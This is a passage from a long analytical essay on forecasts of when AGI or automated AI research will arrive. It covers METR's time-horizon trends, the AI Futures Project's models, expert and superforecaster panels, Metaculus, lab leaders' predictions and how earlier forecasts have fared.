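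The most important limitation is that nearly all the tasks involve software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other work, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen. METR found similar exponential growth in these areas, but from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If a field's horizon is a hundredth of software's and both double every four months, the field will reach software's current level after 6.6 doublings, or a little over two years. A field with slower growth could take far longer.

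Even within software, METR's tasks are unusually tidy, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic tests. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains that people share the graph to suggest that AI may soon replace a large part of the workforce. METR rejects that reading and says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs.

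METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement. METR had AI models design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can't easily improve these skills with reinforcement learning.

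### How the trend compares with work inside the laboratories

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the graph with data that AI companies have released about their own research. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards for ambiguous instructions and broken tools. Extending METR's trend to the newest models gives horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. METR had expected up to about a tenfold gap, because its human times come from people who are new to the code.

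If real-world horizons also double every four months, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of only about twenty months, or five doublings. Naam therefore puts more weight on his claim that between June and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the trend.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows faster growth in task length at lower success rates. It estimates that between March and October the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Their success rate on the longer tasks in October was higher than on the shorter ones in March. So the length of task they could complete at a fixed success rate in this range more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's original trend.

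Both patterns can hold if length is only part of what makes real work hard. In these figures, shortening a task from about three hours to a quarter of an hour raises success only from roughly half to 80%. Success also depends heavily on the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Forecasters can use METR's trend with some confidence to predict when AI will sometimes complete long tasks, but it is a poor guide to when a company could leave the work to AI without checking it.

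### The AI Futures Project's automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, uses these trends to forecast when particular kinds of AI will arrive. It became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that describes month by month how AI might take over AI research. The first milestone in its current model is the automated coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

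The group first dated this machine by choosing a time horizon that seemed long enough and extending METR's trend to it. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years of work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also estimated that horizons were doubling every four months. Starting from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours in April 2026, and counting a working year as 2,000 hours, the calculation is:

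- log₂ (2,000 ÷ 3.1) ≈ 9.3 doublings
- 9.3 × 4 months ≈ 37 months, which is May 2029

Requiring a time horizon of three years instead of one would add only about six months. Whether the doublings get shorter matters more. If each took 10% less time than the one before, reaching the required horizon would take 25 months, until May 2028. One reason to expect shorter doublings is that a person who can manage a six-month project needs to learn little more to manage a year-long one. But nobody knows how much shorter they will get, and the group came to regard this as a serious weakness of the method. It wasn't even sure that any finite time horizon would be enough for an automated coder.

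In August the AI Futures Project added two other methods. Its favourite uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the group tracks the uplift minus 1 and assumes that this quantity keeps doubling:

time remaining = doubling time × log₂ ((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 now, 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. That gives 5 × log₂ 19 ≈ 21 months, or May 2028. The answer depends a good deal on the uplift today, which people find surprisingly hard to measure:

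| Uplift in August 2026 | Where the figure comes from | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic staff | September 2027 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | Top of METR's measured range | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | Bottom of METR's measured range | April 2030 |

METR thinks its figures are too low because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. Anthropic's staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

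The doubling time is no more certain. According to Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. But the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first is a median for a group of thirty heavy users and the second is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months partly because colleagues he respects thought growth was slower than the surveys implied.

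The remaining method uses revenue. The leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an automated coder.

The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident, but this agreement is fairly weak evidence. The same people guessed the inputs for all three, and they admit that they may have unconsciously chosen numbers that fitted their existing views. Lifland saw the results of a simple version of the uplift model before he settled on his own. All three methods also assume that the rapid growth of the last few years will continue, so they would all be wrong if it slowed.

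Between January and April, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their dates came slightly closer in August, when Halstead published his first forecast. His results from the model were a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought these were overconfident and lowered them to 60% and 80%.

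### The November revision

The group made a much larger change on 10 November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave dates for a superhuman AI researcher. This is roughly an AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now all the group's forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed progress by much. Such an AI could presumably do the coding too, so an automated coder should arrive no later.

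Lifland and colleagues changed their minds because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR examined the company's internal evidence and estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, a level that the *AI 2027* scenario does not reach until five months later. In August, they had judged that events were moving only 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

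This evidence is important because METR is independent and saw things that outsiders can't. It also goes further than the estimates from earlier in the year, which showed little sign that AI was speeding up its own development enough to sustain an acceleration. But outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues wrote their update in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

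The date also depends heavily on where the true figure falls in METR's range. If AI has sped up progress only slightly, the feedback from better AI to faster research is weak and may fade as the easy improvements run out. If the true figure is near the top of the range, 2027 is quite plausible. Zvi Mowshowitz takes a middle position in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nobody had built something close to one by the end of 2028, even with no attempt to slow down.

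### A panel of experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute sends new questions every month to a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The panel answered questions about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date for AGI of 2050 from the experts and 2047 from the superforecasters.

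The panel counts a commercially available system as AGI only if it outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each. Running it can cost no more than five times as much as the human labour it matches. This definition is easier to meet than HLMI in two respects, because it leaves out physical work such as bricklaying and surgery and allows the machine to cost more than people. But covering every non-physical occupation makes it very demanding. An AI that outperformed nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants would not qualify if it couldn't match the best tenth of psychotherapists.

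The dates also come with two conditions that are easy to miss. Panellists first gave the chance of AGI before 2100, and the median was 80% for experts and superforecasters alike. They then gave a date on the assumption that it would happen by then. To recover an overall forecast, one can treat the experts' medians as the view of a single person:

- the chance of AGI by 2050 is 80% × 50% = 40%
- to reach 50% overall, the conditional chance must be 50% ÷ 80% = 62.5%
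- the experts' conditional figures are 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so 62.5% falls in about 2057

An article that reports "2050" without the condition therefore makes the experts sound about seven years more optimistic than they are.

The other condition is that more than half of the panel must agree that AGI exists, so the panellists were forecasting expert opinion, which may not match the arrival of the machine. They could easily take a few years to agree that a machine meets such a complicated definition, particularly if it had to be tested in hundreds of occupations. They could also agree too early, if an impressive system came out and few of them checked it against the criteria.

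The panel thinks AI could matter enormously without meeting this definition of AGI. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would have had an impact comparable to that of agriculture or even the rise of humans, whereas their answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance of it arriving by 2039.

Panellists also predicted when AI would complete software tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. These dates already look too late. Before the survey closed, METR found that Mythos Preview could complete tasks of 3.1 hours with 80% success. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings away, which would take about five months at the rate METR reported in November, or ten at the original rate of one doubling every seven months. People who underestimate progress on software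 may also be underestimating progress towards AGI, though completing eight-hour software tasks is far short of outperforming professionals in every office job.

### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts and revise them at any time. It combines the forecasts into a running median that gives more weight to recent ones. Two of its questions about AI are especially well known, and each has drawn more than 1,800 forecasters.

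The easier one is about "weakly general" AI, meaning a single system that can pass a typed Turing test, work out what pronouns refer to in tricky sentences, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university admissions test), and learn to explore the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under a hundred hours of play. In late July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028.

The harder question requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test involving text, images and sound, with judges who are trying to identify it as the machine. It must also assemble a complicated model car from the instructions, answer expert-level exam questions across many subjects and solve difficult programming problems. The median forecast in July was October 2032.

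Both dates came much closer several years ago and have moved little since. The median for weakly general AI dropped from the early 2040s to around 2030 within a few weeks in spring 2022, as companies announced a series of much more capable models. According to Benjamin Todd's 2025 review of expert forecasts, the median for the harder question was about fifty years away in 2020 but had moved to 2031 by the end of 2024. It is now about a year later, although AI has improved enormously since then.

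The details of the questions may explain some of this. Today's systems could probably pass several of the tests already, but the question resolves only when one system passes all of them and someone checks. The model car test depends on robotics, where progress has been slower. So the Metaculus dates could stay where they are even if forecasters become more impressed with AI's intellectual abilities.

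### What the heads of the laboratories expect

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told The Wall Street Journal's magazine in October 2026 that AGI could arrive within two to three years, in 2028 or 2029. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) traces how his estimates have shortened. In December 2025 he thought it could be five to ten years away, and by May 2026 he was suggesting about 2030.

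Hassabis uses one of the strictest definitions of AGI, a system with all the cognitive abilities people have, including those of the greatest scientists and artists. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes a test he has proposed. Developers would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he added physical skill to these abilities, pointing to elite athletes, and said existing systems were nowhere near his standard.

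Gary Marcus shares this definition and thinks AGI won't arrive this decade, for the reasons Hassabis gave at Davos. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) compares the Davos interview with a talk at Stanford a few months later, in which Hassabis expected AGI in 2030, give or take a year. As recently as April 2026, Hassabis listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning among the problems still to solve. He can consistently expect to solve them in three years, but he hasn't explained in detail what changed his mind.

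Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, distinguishes minimal AGI, which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, from full AGI, which covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. He would accept that minimal AGI had arrived if a system passed every test of ordinary human cognition and teams with full access to it then failed to find a weak point after months of searching. In September 2026 he was still comfortable with his estimate of a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. He thought it was too early to declare that AGI had been achieved, though some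 executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had done so.

If minimal AGI arrives in 2028, Legg's full AGI would come between 2031 and 2034. His full AGI is much the same as what Hassabis calls AGI, so the forecasts of these two founders of the same laboratory differ by at least a couple of years.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years, or by about the start of 2028. He avoids the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI", meaning a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work on its own for days or weeks. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away but might also be considerably further off.

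OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman announced this target in October 2025, acknowledging that OpenAI might fail completely, and the company repeated it in September 2026. Companies often set targets they have only a moderate chance of meeting, so March 2028 shouldn't be read as OpenAI's median forecast.

### How far to trust the laboratories

All these people gain when others believe that AGI is close. Investors are more likely to pay for their chips and data centres if they expect an enormous return within a few years. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in autumn 2026. Someone who expected AGI in 2080 would also have been unlikely to found a company to build it. Hassabis has said he uses some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously.

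But they see new models early and know which experiments are working. When METR visited Anthropic, it saw internal evidence, most of which is still not public, and reached conclusions that shifted several independent forecasts. Kokotajlo and colleagues give some weight to the fact that researchers at AI companies keep predicting, in private as well as in public, that research will soon be automated. If none of them expected it by 2029, that would be good evidence that it wasn't coming.

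Inside knowledge should help most with forecasts for the next year or two, because the models that will matter then already exist or are in training. It should help less with predicting when a system could rediscover general relativity, since nobody at Google has seen such a system.

### How much the definitions explain

| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Condition | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
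| Trend in time horizons | AI that completes month-long software tasks half the time | Growth continues at a past rate | January 2027 to February 2028 | Calculated from METR |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Unclear whether it allows for a deliberate slowdown | Median mid-2028 | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | Same | Median mid-2030 | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
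| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Probably in 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | None stated | Under 50% in 2027 | Zvi |
| AI experts, spring 2026 | Panel agrees that AI beats top-tenth professionals in every non-physical occupation | It happens before 2100 | Median 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |
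| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Same | Same | Median 2047 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | None | Median August 2028 | Metaculus |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, including a robotics test | None | Median October 2032 | Metaculus |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI with every human cognitive ability | None stated | 2028 or 2029 | Tom's Guide |
| Legg, September 2026 | AI that does the cognitive tasks most people do | None stated | 50% by 2028 | CNA |
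| Amodei, January 2025 | AI better than almost all people at almost all tasks | None stated | 2027 or 2028 | Free Press Journal |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | A target, not a forecast | March 2028 | OpenAI |
| Published researchers, December 2024 | HLMI | No major disruption to science | 2042 | AI Impacts |

Comparing the dates that the same people give for different machines shows how much definitions matter. The dates for the two Metaculus questions are about four years apart, although only one requires a robot. Legg's dates for his two levels are three to six years apart. For people who follow AI closely, then, a harder definition seems to add several years. The gap between the AI Impacts dates for HLMI and full automation is far larger, at 56 years, but most of those respondents were answering quickly and may have misread a question.

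Different people also give different dates for the same event. In the spring panel, superforecasters and the public were nine years apart on when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks, even though METR can measure whether it does. Kokotajlo and Lifland work in the same office and use the same model and definition of the automated coder, but their median dates for it were still two years apart in April.

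The largest gap in the table is between the laboratory leaders and the panel, and differing definitions can't explain it. Hassabis defines AGI more strictly than the panel does, since his must match the greatest scientists while the panel's must outperform nine tenths of each profession. Yet he expects it about twenty years sooner. Part of the gap exists because the panel answered before Astra and before METR's report on Anthropic, but Hassabis moved his own date by only a year or two between May and October. The delay before panellists agree that AGI exists might explain a few more years. The remaining gap of well over a decade is disagreement about what AI will be able to do.

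Much of this disagreement seems to be about whether AI will speed up its own development and whether its skill at checkable tasks will carry over to other tasks. Forecasters who expect both think AI will master programming, research and the other non-physical occupations within a few years of each other, so their dates hardly depend on which occupation the definition names. Those who expect neither think AI will master each occupation separately, with the hardest perhaps decades after the easiest. Including the word "every" in the definition can move their dates from the 2030s to the second half of the century.

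## How well earlier forecasts have done

Many of the dates people predicted for human-level machines have passed without such machines being built. For most of AI's history, the known mistakes were forecasts that were too early. In the last few years, AI has more often improved faster than forecasters expected, at least on tests with clear scores.

### Early optimism

The researchers who planned the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, told their prospective funder that ten men could make "a significant advance" in two months. The problems included language and self-improvement, according to Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*. Herbert Simon, who helped write some of the first AI programs, predicted with Allen Newell in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took thirty-nine. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*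 (1965), Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. That is close to the definition of HLMI, since it includes physical work. The latest AI Impacts survey puts HLMI in 2042, 57 years after Simon's deadline.

Turing's forecast for the year 2000 did better, though it was still about 25 years early. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, interrogators who had five minutes to decide took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, well above the 30% his forecast required. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) notes that Turing's forecast depended on computers having enough memory, but they had it by 2000. The same list notes that Marvin Minsky disputed the best-known forecast attributed to him, a 1970 magazine quotation that promised a machine of average human intelligence within eight years.

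Lists like this include only failures, so they can't show how often forecasters are wrong. They also favour striking predictions. The median answer in Michie's 1972 survey was fifty years, so at least half of his respondents did not share Simon's optimism. That date, 2022, has also passed, but it was a much more cautious guess than the ones people remember.

### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

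Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tried to study past forecasts more systematically. They used 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had gathered for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and the year given a 50% chance if there was one. He and Sotala counted 62 as expert predictions and 33 as the work of journalists, writers and other amateurs.

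Armstrong and Sotala tested the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Forecasters have some reason to choose that interval, because it makes their work sound important, but most of their career will be over by the deadline. Twenty-one expert predictions (34%) and 13 non-expert predictions (39%) put AI 16 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala called this weak evidence that experts prefer the interval. They were more troubled that the experts' predictions looked so much like everyone else's, and that experts often disagreed with one another by fifty years. They found little support for the rival theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 forecasters named a date within five years of the end of their expected lifespan.

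Armstrong and Sotala thought this poor record was to be expected. Experts tend to judge well when they face the same kind of problem repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. The arrival of the first human-level AI is a one-time event, and most people who forecast it get no feedback. They also distinguished progress by "grind", where many people do a lot of fairly predictable work, from progress that needs a new insight, whose timing nobody can predict. Bostrom's predicted date for the hardware proved right because making faster chips is mostly grind.

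The fifteen predictions that had already failed by 2012 are weaker evidence against the rest than they seem. Armstrong and Sotala took them as a bad sign because they were spread over much the same range of waiting times as the others. But no human-level machine existed, so every prediction whose date had passed was bound to have failed, however good the reasoning behind it. A twenty-year forecast was badly wrong in 1965, but the same forecast made in 2010 points to 2030 and may turn out to be quite a good guess.

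The data also had errors, which AI Impacts corrected in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, first published in 2015. The group removed duplicates, survey results listed as single predictions, and statements that weren't about general AI, then added some missing predictions, leaving 65. The median of Armstrong's dates stayed at 2030, while the average moved from 2040 to 2046. AI Impacts did not repeat the comparison of experts with amateurs, so that finding is still based on the uncorrected list.

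Among predictions in the corrected list made since 2000, the median date for AGI was 2033 for people trying to build it and 2051 for other AI researchers. All six predictions from before 1980 gave a wait shorter than 30 years, the overall median, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time (0.5^6). People who volunteered a prediction in public tended to name dates about ten years earlier than similar people who answered surveys, which partly explains the field's reputation for wild optimism.

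### Milestones that came early

AI Impacts has also asked researchers about narrower achievements, and the dates for some of these can now be checked against events.

| Milestone | Survey | Median date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop worker | 2016 | About 2022 | Not met by then |
| Write a school history essay that earns a high grade | 2016 | 2026 | Chatbots could do it by 2023 |
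| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students | 2016 | 2050 | 2025, by a developer's own account |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2024 | About 2054 | OpenAI claimed one in September 2026 |

The Putnam entry refers to DeepSeekMath-V2. Its Chinese developer, DeepSeek, said it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper. The best student scored 90, though under exam conditions that the model didn't face. OpenAI's claim concerns one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd, who compares the claim with the researchers' date, cautions that formal validation could take several years. But OpenAI has since claimed to have solved hundreds of other open problems, so the 2054 date looks far too late even if this proof fails.

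The table makes the researchers' forecasts look more cautious than they were. A forecast of 2050 can be proved too late as soon as a machine reaches the milestone, but it can't be proved too early until 2050. Nearly all the long-range forecasts that have resolved so far will therefore be ones that gave too late a date. Laundry folding is an exception, because its forecast date was too early and has already passed. Forecasts over a few years are fairer evidence because their deadlines pass soon enough to reveal errors in both directions.

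### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, including some about AI tests. By the time the institute scored the first 38 questions, AI had done much better than most of them expected. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had put on what actually happened:

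| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These are bad misses, but better language models caused all of them, so they are closer to one surprise than four. The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed.

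Across all the resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy considerably, but even the median didn't clearly beat that rule. This is only modest evidence in favour of methods like METR's, because many of the questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly, where simple rules do well.

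The institute's newer panel may have made a similar mistake this year. In late April, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The record was then an hour and a half. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published its figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. That was already above the public's forecast and only slightly below the other two, with more than seven months of the year left, so all three will probably prove too low.

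### Todd's scoring and a more bullish crowd

In October 2026 Todd compared eighteen months of forecasts with what happened. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts were somewhat closer, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that reading a leader's "six months" as six to eighteen months would have worked well.

Todd also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, by his own account. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He attributes the error partly to hedging between the faster trend since 2024 and the slower one before it. He also misjudged how scores rise. When a model is improving steadily, going from 10% to 20% may take no longer than going from 2% to 4%. His revenue forecast may prove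 too high, but he correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he isn't a neutral judge. But his ranking fits the tournament results, which someone else scored.

People who expected rapid progress have predicted benchmark results more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 people who answered a survey around the start of 2025. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

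| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
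| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Even this group was too low on revenue by almost half. It was too high on public concern, so it didn't underestimate everything.

### *AI 2027* and the company leaders

The *AI 2027* scenario is unusually easy to grade because it gives many numbers with dates. Lifland, one of its writers, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began work. Lifland himself expected later dates.

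The AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each measure, it estimated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario, so a pace of 50% means that a change took twice as long as predicted. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion around October instead of June. The best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a forecast of 85%. Overall, the group estimated that progress was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

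That figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which grew roughly on schedule. Weighting every prediction equally gives a pace of 75%, while averaging by category, which the group preferred, gives 58–66%.

At a steady pace, turning the grade into a date is simple. The scenario has AI automating coding at around the start of 2027, about 21 months after its publication:

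- at 65% of the pace, 21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months, or late 2027
- at 75% of the pace, 21 ÷ 0.75 = 28 months, or August 2027

The group thought the first of these dates too early, because it expected computing power to grow more slowly, and moved it to mid-2028.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to 70–90%, and Kokotajlo used 75%. Some of the rise may come from dropping old predictions, including those about the mid-2025 benchmarks. The scenario's largest error was about public attention, which had barely risen on the survey the group used. The scenario also predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the group saw no sign of that. The scenario underestimated revenue. Todd notes that it gave the leading company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

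Naam rates the scenario much lower because he finds that the real research tasks AI can do are less than a hundredth as long as the scenario predicted. The scenario warned that real work might lag behind benchmarks, but a gap this large amounts to more than two years, even if the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months. The scenario is therefore a little behind schedule on tests and revenue but far behind on work inside the companies.

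Company leaders have missed some dates. Elon Musk wrote in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", which *2025 in AI predictions* grades as mostly false. In March 2025 Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Fourteen months later the share at his company was a little over 80%.

*2025 in AI predictions* also records that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but if OpenAI's proof is correct, an AI system solved one about nine months after his deadline. His error would then be much smaller than that of the surveyed researchers, whose median forecast would be about 28 years too late.

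### From benchmarks to human level

The evidence gives little support for adopting the human-level AI date of whoever has predicted benchmarks best. Epoch AI found that, among the 421 forecasters, those who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with people's views about long-term risks.

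This makes sense if the two camps mostly agree about benchmarks. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades. They differ mainly over how much benchmark progress matters. If a reader considers early and late arrival equally likely, the reader might give a model a 60% chance of reaching a certain test score if the early camp is right and a 50% chance if the late camp is right. When a model reaches that score, the reader's confidence in early arrival should rise only from 50% to about 55% (0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.5)).

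A better question would be one to which the two camps give different probabilities, such as whether some company will run its whole accounts department without human accountants by 2029. If the early camp gives that a 40% chance and the late camp gives it 5%, a reader who starts out 50% confident in the early camp would become 89% confident if it happens and 39% confident if it doesn't.

A fair test would need a good number of questions like this, on different kinds of work, so that one advance in language models couldn't settle them all. Both camps would have to agree on the wording beforehand and give probabilities, and someone else would have to decide the answers. The usual score is the squared error, (p − r)², where p is the forecast and r is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% scores 0.95, the experts'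 8.6% scores 0.84, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. A forecaster can do badly on one question through bad luck, so only the average over many questions means much.

Few existing forecasts meet these conditions. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, written to oppose the *AI 2027* scenario, predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027. METR's estimate that AI has already helped to make Anthropic's progress about twice as fast could support or contradict this, depending on what "meaningfully" means. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) has a clearer example. Its author gave an 80% chance that AI would not play a game like *Pokémon* as well as a typical ten-year-old this year. The author considers that already falsified, since a Claude model finished one in about fifty hours in June, though even a well-calibrated forecaster's 80% predictions should fail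 about one time in five.

A more relevant question in the 2022 tournament asks whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, though the result will depend on one philosopher's opinion.

Before the outcome is known, people sometimes grade long-range forecasts against other forecasts. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls Cotra's 2020 conclusion "twenty years too late". That verdict depends on AGI arriving in about 2030, which may happen but hasn't yet.

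### Whether to move today's medians

The record justifies adjusting current forecasts, though not all in the same direction. Large groups of researchers and superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated measurable progress, so their medians should probably come earlier. The spring panel's experts gave 2050 for AGI, 24 years away. If everything moved twice as fast as they assumed, AGI would arrive in 12 years, in 2038. But the evidence of underestimation comes mostly from tasks that a computer can check. If those tasks account for half of the wait and only that half speeds up, the wait is 6 + 12 = 18 years, which gives 2044. A shift of five to ten years seems reasonable, and a larger one would need evidence from other kinds of work. AI Impacts' 2042 for HLMI could move about five years earlier, as it did between the last two rounds. Its respondents answered before the progress of 2025 and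 2026, but HLMI also includes physical work, where there is less reason to think their forecasts were too late.

The earliest forecasts should move later. By its writers' own assessment, events have moved at 65–90% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted, which would make a predicted wait about 10–50% longer. Todd's rule is to multiply the waits that company leaders predict by one to three. Applied to Hassabis's estimate of two to three years, the rule gives a date between 2028 and 2035, although Todd derived it from much shorter predictions. These corrections would narrow the gap between the two ends of the debate to perhaps a decade.

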